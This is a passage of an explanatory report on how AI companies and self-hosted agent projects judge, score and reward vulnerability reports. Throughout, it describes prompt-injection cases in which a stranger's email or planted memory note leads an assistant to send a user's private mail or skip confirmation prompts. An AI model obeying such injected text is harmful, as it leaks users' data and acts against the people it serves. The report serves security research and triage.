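Researchers usually settle this by planting a marker, which is made-up data that exists in only one place. For outcome C, the researcher creates a victim's account and puts an email containing a long random string in its mailbox. The researcher then sends the attack from outside, asks the assistant for a summary as the victim would, and monitors a server that stands in for the attacker's. If the string arrives there, the assistant has moved private data. There are about 10³¹ possible strings of 20 lowercase letters and digits, so the model has no realistic chance of inventing the right one.

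Three precautions make this evidence much stronger. The string must not appear in the attacker's email, or the assistant might just be sending the attacker's words back. Each run needs a new string, because an assistant with memory could repeat one it saved earlier. The researcher should also run the same request without the attacker's email. If the data leaves the mailbox anyway, the product has a fault, but the email did not cause it.

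The attacker's server log shows when the data arrived, and the product maker's log of tool calls shows which calls the model made and whether ordinary code carried them out. Outside researchers seldom have the maker's log, but they can give the times and account names staff need to find the right entries. For a harmful action, such as deleting a file, the researcher can log in normally and check the account before and after the attack, instead of asking the assistant what it did.

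Markers also let researchers show that strangers' data is at risk without looking at any of it. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that any "victim" in OpenAI's safety programme must be a test account that the researcher owns, and Google had the same rule. Under OpenAI's 2024 rules, a researcher who came across other people's data had to stop testing, report it at once and delete all copies. To demonstrate outcome D, a researcher can sign up as two customers of the email company and plant a marker in one customer's mailbox. If the other customer's assistant can read the marker, the researcher has shown that the system fails to keep customers' data separate, without exposing anyone's private data.

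### Attacks that work only sometimes

Even a well-documented attack may fail when the maker's staff try it. Brown and Jaycox wrote that a clear report with a video was sometimes not enough for Google to reproduce a problem. Closely related models can respond differently to the same input, and a model's training can change between the report and the test, so a problem may disappear and come back. Even an unchanged model can give different replies to the same input. Staff who see an attack fail can't tell whether they are doing something wrong, whether the report is mistaken, or whether the attack works "about once every hundred times" and they need to keep trying.

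Staff may need many tries to reproduce an attack that rarely works. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, staff have a 63% chance of seeing the attack work in a hundred tries, and they need 299 tries for a 95% chance. Twenty failures are weak evidence that the attack doesn't work, because an attack with a 1% success rate fails twenty times in a row 82% of the time.

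The assumption that tries are independent may also be wrong. Suppose an attack works every time for the one customer in a hundred who has a certain setting switched on, and never for anyone else. Its success rate across all customers is 1%, but staff who test it with the setting off could try ten thousand times without success. To reproduce the attack, they need to know the reporter's settings. A good report therefore records the model and its version, the tools connected to it, the product's settings and the date, as well as the number of tries and successes.

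tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty*, a blog post from May 2026, proposes that researchers report a success rate over at least 20 tries, along with a log of at least one full success. That would let staff check a claim such as "12 successes in 50" instead of closing the report when their first try fails. Twenty tries is too few for rare attacks, though. Even an attack that works 8% of the time has a 19% chance of producing no success in twenty.

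### The 50% threshold

OpenAI (2026) set a much higher bar in March, when it opened a bounty programme for safety and abuse problems. One category covers attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a user's agent and gets it to do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information. The behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. The announcement does not specify how many tries to run, although the number makes a large difference.

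Eight successes in 10 tries do not establish a true success rate above 50%. A fair coin lands heads at least 8 times in 10 about 5.5% of the time. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates compatible with a result, and the exact 95% interval for 8 in 10 is 44% to 97%, which includes 50%. For 15 in 20, the interval is 51% to 91%, so that result narrowly establishes a rate above 50%. Its observed rate is lower, at 75%, but the extra tries narrow the range.

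Staff who try an attack ten times and accept it if it works at least five times will wrongly accept some attacks and wrongly reject others. An attack with a true success rate of 40% passes that test 37% of the time, and one with a true success rate of 60% fails it 17% of the time.

Researchers can also fool themselves by testing many versions of an attack and reporting only the best. If someone writes twenty versions and tries each ten times, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one will succeed 8 times or more, even if every version has a true success rate of 50%. The remedy is to use these tries only to choose the best version, then measure its success rate in a fresh set.

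A 50% threshold would be hard to defend as a definition of a vulnerability. An attacker who can send the same email to 10,000 users needs only a 1% success rate to rob about a hundred of them. The post on tianpan.co gives the example of an agent that handles a million tool calls a day, where an 8% success rate would mean 80,000 unauthorised transfers. That figure assumes that every call meets the attack, which is far-fetched, but a much smaller share would still be alarming.

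An attack that rarely succeeds is more serious if failed attempts do the attacker no harm and nobody sees them, because the attacker can keep trying until one works. If each failure leaves a strange email in front of the user, or a failed tool call in a log that someone reads, three hundred attempts against one person will probably attract attention. A report on a low-rate attack is therefore more convincing if it shows what the victim and the maker would see when the attack fails.

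The threshold makes more sense as a way to limit the time spent on triage. An attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of working at least once in five tries, so a member of staff can confirm it within minutes. The threshold also helps engineers test a fix. If the old attack worked half the time and now fails five times in a row, the fix has probably had an effect. For an attack that worked 1% of the time, they would need about 345 failures in a row to be as confident. The threshold also encourages researchers to find out what makes an attack work before they report it.

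OpenAI's programme supports this reading. It accepts problems that "don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability" and sends others to a separate security bounty, so the threshold determines which reports the programme will reward. The CVE definition sets no minimum success rate. A company with such a threshold still needs a channel for reports of attacks that rarely succeed but do severe damage, and staff with time to run such an attack 300 times.

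Other makers use judgment instead of a number. For attacks that infer whether a given record was in a model's training data, Microsoft's AI classification applies only if an attacker can reach "a sufficient level of confidence or accuracy". This standard is more flexible than OpenAI's rule but harder for researchers to plan around.

### How severe is it? One score in full

Severity is separate from validity, because a real flaw may do little damage and a report of a severe one may be false. The most common measure of severity is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Version 4.0 is the latest, but Microsoft has used version 3.1 for leaks in its Copilot assistants.

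An analyst chooses a setting for each of eight metrics. Published records abbreviate each choice. For example, AV:N means the attack vector is "network". For a zero-click leak, in which the victim does nothing to help the attacker, the analyst might choose the settings in the table below.

| Metric | Setting | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | The attacker can be anywhere on the internet | 0.85 |
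| Attack complexity | Low | The attacker can expect repeatable success | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | None | The attacker needs no account | 0.85 |
| User interaction | None | The victim need not take part | 0.85 |
| Scope | Changed | The harm reaches something under a different access-control authority | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality | High | The attacker gets all the data, or some that is seriously damaging | 0.56 |
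| Integrity | Low | The attacker can alter data to a limited extent | 0.22 |
| Availability | None | The service keeps running | 0 |

FIRST's formula first combines the three kinds of harm:

1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568

Because the scope has changed, the impact is:

7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.717

The ease of attack, which FIRST calls exploitability, is:

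8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

The score is 1.08 times the sum of the last two figures, with a maximum of 10:

1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.29

NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* specifies that analysts always round up to one decimal place, which gives 9.3. Anything from 9.0 upwards is critical.

Two real records have exactly these settings. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives them for EchoLeak, a leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) gives them for a later leak in the same product. The STAR Labs page also gives an adjusted score of 8.1, because no exploit code was known and Microsoft had released a fix.

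The formula is precise, but people can disagree about the settings that go into it. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists EchoLeak at 7.5, with the scope unchanged and no harm to integrity. The scope setting could be argued either way. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) says that an SQL injection usually leaves the scope unchanged if the website and its database share credentials, and an assistant that reads mail with its user's credentials looks similar. But the assistant and the mail service may each control access separately, which would support a changed scope.

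User interaction is equally open to interpretation. In outcome C, the user asks for a summary. An analyst who counts that request as user interaction would change one setting in the worked example and get a score of 8.2 instead of 9.3.

CVSS also deals awkwardly with chance, because attack complexity has only two settings. "Low" means the attacker can expect repeatable success, and "High" means success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. Changing only this setting to "High" lowers the score in the worked example to 7.5, whether the attack works once in three tries or once in three hundred. Doubt about the report has a smaller effect. If nobody can reproduce a problem or explain its cause, an analyst can mark confidence in the report as "Unknown", which multiplies the score by 0.92.

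Makers' own ratings can differ from the CVSS score. The Next Web reported that in June 2026 Microsoft rated another Copilot leak Critical on its own scale, although its CVSS score was 6.5, or medium. The victim had to click once on a link. Microsoft's published classification for AI systems would seem to make such a leak Important, not Critical, but Microsoft describes that document as a guideline. FIRST warns that CVSS measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk, which also depends on factors such as who is exposed and who is attacking.

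### Flaws combined with intended behaviour

An attack on an agent often combines one flaw with several features that work as designed. In its Windows classification, Microsoft puts a flaw in a more serious class if an attacker can achieve that class's effect by combining the flaw with intended behaviour. In Microsoft's example, an attacker combines a flaw that grants extra privileges with intended Windows behaviour to run code remotely.

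The same reasoning would apply to an email assistant that saves notes between conversations. Suppose a fault in the notes feature lets an outsider add a line to a user's notes. By itself this is minor tampering, but the assistant is designed to read its notes at the start of every conversation and to send mail when there is a reason to. If a planted note gets it to send private mail to the outsider, the fault would rate as data theft under the rule. The maker could not dismiss the theft by arguing that reading notes and sending mail are both intended features.

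The rule raises the rating of an existing flaw, but it doesn't cover cases where every step is by design, as a maker might claim of outcome C. Microsoft's AI classification covers such cases by treating the injection itself as the flaw and rating it by the "resulting security impact". Sending mail is then still by design, but it counts towards the severity.

FIRST has separate advice for chains of two or more vulnerabilities. The analyst lists each vulnerability with its own score, then scores the chain by how easy the first is to exploit and how much impact the last has. In FIRST's example, one flaw lets a remote attacker run code with limited effects if a user helps, and the other lets someone with a local account take over the machine. The flaws score 6.3 and 7.8 separately, but the chain scores 8.8 because the remote attacker can now do everything the local one could.

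Neither rule allows speculation. FIRST tells analysts to score the final result they are confident an attacker can achieve. If a web server reveals an administrator's password, they should score only the loss of the password unless they know of a place where the attacker could use it to take over the server. A researcher who finds a key in an assistant's reply should therefore show what it gives access to, if the programme's rules allow that, or claim only that the key leaked.

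### Harms that CVSS does not fit

CVSS rates harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. If a jailbroken chatbot writes hateful text for the person who asked for it, or explains how to make a weapon, an analyst who finds no harm to any of the three must score the behaviour 0.

In *Beyond CVSS*, Barlow (2026) argues that CVSS still suits many AI security findings, such as an injection that gets a shop's chatbot to reveal another customer's order, but that harmful content needs a different scale because the damage depends on where the content appears. Hateful text in an advertisement for a children's book does far more harm to a company than the same text on an internal page. Barlow proposes that each company define its own worst cases and rate findings by the outcome, the audience and how repeatable the result is, with no extra credit for a clever method. Barlow works for Intigriti,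 a bug bounty platform that sells this kind of tailored scoring, but CVSS is still a poor fit for harmful content.

Outcomes A and B show that the gap extends beyond jailbreaks. FIRST defines integrity as the trustworthiness of information, so an analyst could classify a summary slanted by a stranger's email as a limited loss of integrity. With the scope unchanged and no user interaction, that gives a score of 5.3. A summary that a stranger's email turned into pirate verse could get the same score, although the slanted summary may lose the user a contract and the verse wastes only a few seconds.

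When companies tailor their scales, scores from different companies no longer mean the same thing, and a researcher can't predict how a company will rate a finding. FIRST's guide offers a compromise in which an industry adds its own metrics for things like privacy or safety and keeps the standard ones unchanged. Microsoft avoids the problem for now by not giving content issues a severity rating. It decides only whether each one is in scope for investigation, taking into account how detailed the model's response was and whether the information was already available elsewhere.

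## How do Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic draw the line?

All four companies treat it as a security problem when an attacker gets one of their AI products to reveal another customer's data, but not when someone persuades a chatbot to write something rude. They differ over the cases in between, especially when a stranger's text misleads a model into misusing permissions it has been granted.

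Most of the written rules at Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are for their bug bounties, programmes that pay outside researchers for reports. A bounty's scope shows what a company will pay for, which isn't always what it will fix or call a vulnerability. The companies revise their rules often, so it matters which version a researcher is reading.

### Microsoft's AI bug bar

Microsoft sets out its criteria in a severity classification for AI systems called a "bug bar". Microsoft (2023) launched it to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common way to discuss how serious a report is. In June 2026, it had two groups of security vulnerabilities and a separate list of content issues.

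The first group, "inference manipulation", covers attacks that change a model's response to a particular request without changing the model. The two types are prompt injection and input perturbation, which means altering a valid input so that the model gets it wrong, for example by doctoring a photo so that the model misidentifies it. Microsoft rates both types by what the attacker gains, regardless of how sophisticated the method is. An attack that steals another user's data or takes privileged actions on their behalf is Critical if it works without that user clicking anything, and Important if it needs at least one click.

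Microsoft also lists a milder impact, in which the attacker can only "influence or manipulate the generated output", but the June 2026 version leaves its severity blank. Microsoft may give such cases no security rating, or it may have left the table incomplete. The first explanation fits the rest of the document better, because Microsoft defines prompt injection as producing "a specific security impact" and assesses content issues separately. But a researcher who has made an assistant write a misleading summary can't be sure from the table how Microsoft would rate it.

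The second group, "inferential information disclosure", covers attacks that use a model's normal interface to work out information the attacker shouldn't know. If the attacker gets the same information another way, such as from a badly configured storage account, Microsoft applies its ordinary categories. The rating depends on how sensitive the information is.

| What the attacker works out | Confidential or highly confidential | General | Public |
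|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| A sensitive detail of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| A whole training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| A sensitive property of the training data overall | Moderate | Low | Low |
| The model's architecture or weights | Critical | Important | Low |
| What another user typed | Important | Low | Low |

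The first row concerns membership in the training data, which can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model on its patients' records, anyone who could confirm that a person's record was among them would learn that the person had been a patient. The fifth row includes using a model's answers to build a copy that works the same way, even without seeing the original weights.

The two groups overlap. In Microsoft's example for the last row, an attacker uses a specially crafted input to make a model reveal part of another user's input. Microsoft rates this Important at most. But the attacker is also using a prompt to exfiltrate another user's data with no action by the victim, which is rated Critical in the first group. Microsoft doesn't explain which rating takes precedence.

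System prompts are an exception to the second group. Microsoft does not consider it a vulnerability to extract one, whatever the method.

The content list has eleven categories, including information about weapons of mass destruction that isn't readily available to the public, election falsehoods, unfair treatment of minorities, and swearing. Microsoft may investigate a jailbreak in one of these categories without treating it as a security vulnerability. Its security team can't accept reports of child sexual abuse material, and Microsoft sends people who find such material to other channels.

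Microsoft's bounty rules are separate from the bug bar. Under the December 2024 rules of its AI bounty, injections that affected only the attacker typically earned no reward.

### Google's reward rules

Until October 2025, Google handled AI reports in a programme for abuse risks, which it defined as features that can do unexpected damage when someone uses them in an unexpected way. One of its examples is an app that lets people import their contacts to see which friends have joined. Without a limit on the number of lookups, a spammer could use this feature to build a large database of users. Google held that a vulnerability needs a fix, while an abuse risk often comes with the feature and needs measures to stop people exploiting it at scale.

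In October 2023, Google published a table showing which AI reports it would accept (Google, 2023). It excluded harmful uses of an AI product that were already possible with other tools, such as getting an answer that anyone could find online. By March 2025, Google accepted reports of two kinds of prompt injection. One was invisible to victims and changed the state of their accounts or assets. The other targeted a tool whose response was "used to make decisions that directly affect victim users". Google accepted reports of an extracted system prompt only if the prompt contained sensitive information, and excluded false or forbidden content that people generated in their own sessions.

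The rows on other attacks had similar conditions. Someone who extracted training data had to recover sensitive, non-public information. Someone who planted a hidden trigger in a model, or tampered with its training data, had to show that the model's output would change a victim's account or data. A misclassification counted if an attacker could reliably use it to get past a security control.

Two of Google's security managers later admitted that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. In October 2025 Google moved AI issues into a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program. It has eight categories, S1, S2 and A1 to A6, and the letters evidently stand for security and abuse. S1 is the most serious and covers attacks that change a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact". Google calls these rogue actions. SecurityWeek's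 *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* described the full range of attacks that Google would accept:

- changing a victim's account or data
- leaking sensitive information without the user's approval
- other exfiltration of data
- stealing a model's parameters
- persistently manipulating a victim's AI environment
- turning on server-side features without authorisation
- persistently denying people the service
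- planting web code on a Google site that makes phishing convincing and persists for other users

Google's rewards depend on the attack and the product. The flagship products are Search, the Gemini apps and the main Workspace applications, such as Gmail. Reporting a rogue action can earn $20,000 in a flagship product and $15,000 in a standard product, such as the coding agent Jules. Reporting a leak of sensitive data can earn $15,000 in either tier. Reports of phishing and model theft earn up to $5,000, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. Bonuses for novelty and report quality can raise the maximum to $30,000.

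News reports on the launch disagreed about prompt injection. SecurityWeek reported that it was out of scope, along with jailbreaks and alignment issues, while TechRadar included it among the vulnerabilities covered. Google's categories suggest how both could be right. An injection that only changes what a model writes is a content issue, but one that makes Gemini leak a victim's mail qualifies because of the leak. Google's definition of an AI-related issue supports this reading. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reported that interaction with a model, for example in ordinary language, must be integral to the vulnerability or abuse issue.

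Google asks people to report content issues through the feedback button in each product. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that the button captures details, such as the model version and the user's context, that Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model.

In 2025, Google paid $890,000 for AI-related reports, about 5% of its $17.1 million total, according to TechRepublic's *Google Bug Hunter Claims $500K From AI-Assisted Vulnerability Pipeline* (2026). Its dedicated AI programme, open for less than three months of that year, accounted for $350,000.

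### OpenAI's two bounties

OpenAI runs a Security Bug Bounty and, since March 2026, a Safety Bug Bounty. In the security programme's July 2024 rules, OpenAI excluded anything about the content of prompts and responses unless it had an "additional directly verifiable security impact" on a service the programme covered. OpenAI asked people to report model problems through a separate form and did not pay for those reports.

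The Safety Bug Bounty fills part of that gap. It accepts third-party prompt injections that hijack a user's agent, if the attack can be reproduced at least 50% of the time. It also accepts reports of agents that carry out forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, or that take other actions with "plausible and material harm". The program also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways to bypass account controls, such as evading a ban, though these have little to do with what a model does for its user.

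A report to OpenAI must describe a design or implementation issue that an attacker can abuse to cause material harm, and there must be clear steps to fix it. The company told researchers that it "cannot reward requests for general product improvements", ITPro reported. Its public programme excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI invites selected researchers to private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological risks in ChatGPT Agent.

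Staff from both programmes triage the reports and may move a report from one programme to the other "depending on scope and ownership". OpenAI's one firm rule is that a flaw belongs in the security programme if it lets users reach features, data or functions beyond their authorised permissions. Outcome D, in which an assistant opens another customer's mailbox, clearly belongs there.

Outcome C, in which the assistant sends its user's mail to a stranger, is harder to place. The announcement lists this sort of attack in the safety programme, although stealing mail is a conventional breach of confidentiality. That programme can cover a report whether or not it describes a security vulnerability. A report of Outcome C might also meet the 2024 security rules, because the theft is a security impact that staff can verify.

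The choice of programme affects what a researcher earns. The safety programme launched with a maximum reward of $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Pogorelec (2026) reported in November that OpenAI's main bug bounty, which had a maximum of $20,000 in 2024, now offers up to $172,000, including bonuses, for exceptional critical findings (*OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The choice may also affect whether a finding gets a CVE, because OpenAI's CVE policy excludes model safety problems.

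### Anthropic's line between code and model

Anthropic divides reports by where the fault lies. In the May 2026 version of its policy on HackerOne, a platform that hosts bug bounties, Anthropic limits the programme to vulnerabilities in its "infrastructure and code". Issues with a model's content and responses, including jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, are out of scope. Anthropic still welcomes reports of them and provides a separate email address for reports on model safety.

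This division is clear for a stolen password or a swearing chatbot, but much less clear for an injected agent. In outcome C, the model wrongly follows a stranger's instructions, and then ordinary code searches the mailbox and sends the mail. Anthropic's policy never mentions prompt injection. The better reading seems to be that the policy covers this attack, because the excluded examples are all about what a model says and the policy opens by calling the security of systems and user data Anthropic's "top priority". A strict reader could still attribute the whole attack to the model's response and exclude it, so a researcher would have to submit a report to find out which reading Anthropic applies.

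Anthropic's notes on Claude Code, its coding agent, also support the second reading. The agent normally asks permission before it runs a command, and Anthropic accepts reports of ways to bypass that prompt. In the May version, Anthropic warned that it was already working on a broader fix and would probably close many such reports as duplicates. Closing a report for that reason doesn't mean the behaviour was expected.

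Claude Code also has a mode in which it edits files without asking. If other software on the computer then runs the edited files, Anthropic considers this the responsibility of the user who turned the mode on, not a vulnerability.

Anthropic may pay a researcher $100 for a report that falls between a vulnerability and expected behaviour, if the report leads the company to describe a security risk in its documentation. In such cases the product works as designed, but users needed a warning.

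### GitHub's rules for Copilot

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, applies the same ideas in much more detail to a single product, its AI coding assistant Copilot. In the November 2026 version of its rules, GitHub acknowledges that outsiders may try to influence Copilot through comments, files and other content it reads. GitHub pays nothing for a report that shows only this influence. To qualify, a report must show a concrete security impact, such as extra privileges, data exposed across customers or repositories (the folders that hold a project's code), or actions that skip a required confirmation.

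GitHub then defines the boundary for each part of the product. Its coding agent works on a task in one repository and proposes changes for a person to review. Anyone allowed to assign tasks there can direct the agent, and a task's text is meant to influence what it does. A valid report shows the agent reaching a repository, secret or network resource outside its assignment, or getting changes into a protected part of the project without the required review.

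If hostile text leads Copilot to propose a change and the user accepts it, GitHub says the result "follows from your decision". For the behaviour to count as a vulnerability, a researcher must show that Copilot applied or ran a change without the confirmation that step normally requires.

GitHub also enforces billing limits but does not count them as a security boundary. It treats getting more use of Copilot than you paid for as abuse of the service, which its support staff handle. Using up another organisation's allowance, however, does cross a security boundary.

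The long list of closed reports may partly reflect how many GitHub receives. In July, GitHub split its bug bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

### Six findings under five sets of rules

The table below applies these rules to the four outcomes of the email attack, as well as to a jailbreak and a leaked system prompt. It assumes that each company makes the email assistant. For GitHub, code repositories replace mailboxes. "In" means that the report counts as a security or safety problem under the rules, and "out" means that it doesn't. These are interpretations of the rules, and the companies might decide differently.

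| Finding | Microsoft | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: summary in pirate verse | No rating given | Out | Out | Probably out | Out |
| B: slanted summary | No rating given | Probably out | Unclear | Probably out | Out |
| C: private mail sent to a stranger | In, probably Critical | In | In, if it works at least half the time | Unclear, probably in | Depends on the product |
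| D: another customer's mailbox opened | In | In | In, as security | In | In |
| Jailbreak | Possible content issue | Out | Out of both public bounties | Out | No specific rule |
| Leaked system prompt | Not a vulnerability | In only if sensitive, under the older rules | Unclear | Unclear | No specific rule |

The companies agree most clearly on D, where the fault is in ordinary software. They nearly agree on A, because the verse does no harm that counts under any of the rules.

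The companies differ most on Outcome C, though most would accept it in some form. Microsoft's rating depends on whether the user's request for a summary counts as interaction. The user clicked on nothing the attacker sent, so Critical seems the better rating. Google would count the theft as a leak of sensitive data. A researcher could also argue that it was a rogue action, because the assistant changed the account by sending mail. Google's reward panel pays the highest amount allowed by either its abuse or its security reward table.

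Suppose the attack in C works one time in five. Microsoft could still rate it Critical, since its ratings for injection have no minimum success rate. OpenAI's safety programme would reject it, and the researcher would have to submit it to the security programme instead.

Under GitHub's rules, whether a report of stolen private code qualifies depends on which GitHub product the attack used. If hostile text makes GitHub's coding agent send the code to an outside server, the report qualifies because the agent has reached a network resource beyond its assignment. GitHub also runs an MCP server, a connector that lets other AI programs use GitHub with the user's own credentials. If hostile text leads one of those programs to fetch the code through the connector and publish it, GitHub treats this as prompt injection, because the connector returned only what the user was entitled to see. GitHub would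 accept a report only if the connector itself went beyond the user's rights.

This rule seems reasonable, since GitHub controls what its own agent can reach but not how someone else's program behaves. But each company involved may think another should fix the problem. PromptRiskDB, an online collection of AI attacks, describes one in which researchers manipulated users' conversation histories in Claude, Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT. Anthropic closed the report because the attack was local, and Microsoft found that it didn't bypass a security boundary. OpenAI replied that it was up to Microsoft to patch the behaviour.

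None of the rules deals well with B. Under Google's older table, a researcher could have argued that the slanted summary directly affected a victim, because the user relied on it to make a decision. None of Google's eight newer categories clearly fits, unless the slant persists across conversations. OpenAI might accept the financial loss as material harm, but the researcher would also have to show clear steps to fix the problem, and nobody knows how to guarantee a fair summary. Microsoft's content category for misleading information concerns attempts to manipulate "public understanding", whereas B deceives one customer.

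Microsoft rules out leaked system prompts altogether, while Google's older rules considered what the prompt contained. If the prompt held a working password, the two approaches might still lead to the same result, because Microsoft could treat whatever the password gave access to as a separate flaw. OpenAI's safety programme covers proprietary information, and a researcher could argue that this includes the company's own system prompts, but the programme's announcement doesn't mention them.

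### How other AI companies treat the same reports

The four companies have unusually detailed rules. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, searched for the vulnerability reporting rules of 264 companies that sell products with substantial AI capabilities. The companies came from the market research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories. The search found rules or at least a contact address for 168 companies and nothing for the other 96 (36%).

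Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI problems in their rules. Piao and colleagues divided the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two of the researchers independently sorted a random sample of 100 passages and largely agreed (Cohen's kappa was 0.816, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The team then counted how often the rules explicitly accepted or excluded each type of problem.

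| Type of problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Companies were most willing to accept problems that they described in terms of the security rule an attacker breaks. Piao and colleagues say this supports the view that AI vulnerabilities fit existing policies. They reason that a company should fix a leak of customer data whether the cause is SQL injection or prompt injection. They compare the new demands about content to expecting a spell-checker to stop correcting the grammar of abusive letters.

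The counts are small, however, and the types overlap. One company might classify a prompt injection that steals data as data access, while another might classify it as prompt injection. The counts therefore partly reflect how companies word their rules.

The reasons for exclusion resemble the two questions about boundaries and harm. Eight companies cited too little demonstrable impact, and seven said the supposed attack was expected model behaviour. Five said they couldn't reproduce such problems consistently. Fewer cited low risk or said that no patch was possible.

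Bounty rewards are mixed evidence of how seriously companies take AI vulnerability reports. Of 33 bounty programs with public rewards for AI vulnerabilities, 20 paid the same as for conventional ones, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None had a higher maximum reward for AI vulnerabilities than for conventional ones.

Piao and colleagues also sorted all 264 companies by approach. They called 46 proactive for clarifying how to report AI problems, and 115 silent. The remaining 103 were restrictive, though only seven explicitly refused AI reports and the rest had no reporting channel. Microsoft, Google and Anthropic were among the nine most supportive companies. OpenAI and GitHub were among those that sent AI problems to an unpaid alternative channel. The study's data ends in August 2025, before OpenAI opened its safety programme and Google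 reorganised its own, so the description of OpenAI is out of date.

A company may accept reports of AI vulnerabilities even if its policy doesn't mention them. Cursor, which makes AI coding software, did not mention them in its rules, but it had fixed a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to run code through its agent.

The study's widest gap between reported incidents and what companies accept as vulnerabilities concerns harmful content. Discrimination, toxic output and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to companies in their sample, but only 5% of companies accepted reports of them as vulnerabilities. Press coverage probably inflates the 41% figure, since a chatbot's offensive remark makes news more easily than a flaw that a company quietly fixes. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track these harms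 through a separate reporting channel and share enough data for outsiders to study how much damage they do, but they don't argue that bounties should cover them.

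## How do developers of coding tools and self-hosted agents draw the line?

Developers of agents that run on the user's own machine mostly ask whether an attacker got past a control, such as a login, a sandbox or a confirmation prompt. They give little weight to whether the agent ran a command, because people install these agents to do that.

Coding tools and self-hosted agents need a different threat model from hosted chatbots. A threat model sets out who is trusted and which attackers a product should defend against. Many customers share a hosted service, so a customer who runs a command outside the sandbox endangers the company and everyone else on the service. A coding agent such as Claude Code runs on a developer's laptop with the developer's own permissions, so it can install packages and delete files just as the developer can. A researcher who gets the agent to open a password file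 could have opened the same file in a text editor.

As with the email assistant, the danger comes from outsiders whose text reaches the agent, for example in a project the developer has downloaded. The agent's maker therefore has to decide whose text the agent may act on, and which controls should still work if it acts on anyone else's.

### The trusted operator

OpenClaw is an open-source, self-hosted agent that connects a language model to the host computer's command line, files and browser, and to messaging services such as WhatsApp and Slack. It first appeared in November 2025 under another name and became very popular within weeks of its relaunch in January 2026, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026).

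In OpenClaw, a central program called the gateway receives messages and passes commands to the devices the user has connected. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* assumes that each gateway serves one trusted operator, or a team whose members trust each other. It treats anyone who logs in to the gateway or can edit its configuration files as a trusted operator. It also treats any plugin the operator has installed as trusted, because plugins run with the same rights as OpenClaw itself.

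Developers of these tools do not trust the model. OpenClaw's *Security Policy* tells researchers to assume that injected text can manipulate the model. The maintainers want operators to decide first who may talk to the agent and then where it may act, with limits that let a manipulated model do little damage. In their experience, most failures are cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked".

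On a hosted product, opening another customer's mailbox (outcome D in the email example) is plainly a vulnerability. Under OpenClaw's model, the maintainers would close the equivalent report, because they never promised to separate people who share a gateway. If two colleagues share one, any agent running outside the sandbox can by default read and search every conversation on it, whichever colleague it belongs to. The maintainers tell people who don't trust each other to run separate gateways, ideally on separate machines or under separate operating-system accounts.

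### What OpenClaw wants in a report

A report to OpenClaw must include a severity assessment, steps to reproduce the problem, demonstrated impact and advice on fixing it. For the fastest triage, the researcher should also identify the exact lines of code, test the latest version and tie the impact to a documented trust boundary. The researcher must also state that the attack doesn't depend on hostile operators sharing a gateway.

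The maintainers say they make these demands because AI-powered scanners produce so many findings. They expect the requirement for a proposed fix to filter out people who don't understand what their scanner has flagged. It probably does this less well now that an AI tool can write a plausible fix as easily as a plausible report. But the maintainers are volunteers with no budget for bounties, so it is reasonable for them to ask researchers to do more of the work.

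The policy also lists reports that the maintainers usually close without changing any code, including those in which:

- injected text misleads the model, but no control fails
- an authorised person uses a local feature as intended, such as saving a conversation to a file of their choice
- one operator can see another's data on a shared gateway
- the operator's own settings, such as a badly written search pattern, make the software hang
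- a website protection is missing on an installation that only the same computer can reach
- a scanner flags code that doesn't exist, or a flaw that nobody can reproduce

In several of these cases, the supposed attacker already has the operator's rights. Researchers often miss this with session keys, which determine which conversation a message belongs to. A researcher who mistakes the key for a password will report that it fails to keep people out, although the maintainers never meant it to.

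The rule on memory is harder to apply. OpenClaw stores the agent's long-term notes in ordinary files, and the maintainers exclude attacks that require write access to them. That makes sense when an intruder edits the notes directly, since anyone with that access could do worse. But a stranger without that access might use a web page to persuade the agent to write a malicious note. The policy doesn't discuss this case, so whether it counts as a vulnerability probably depends on the rule for prompt injection.

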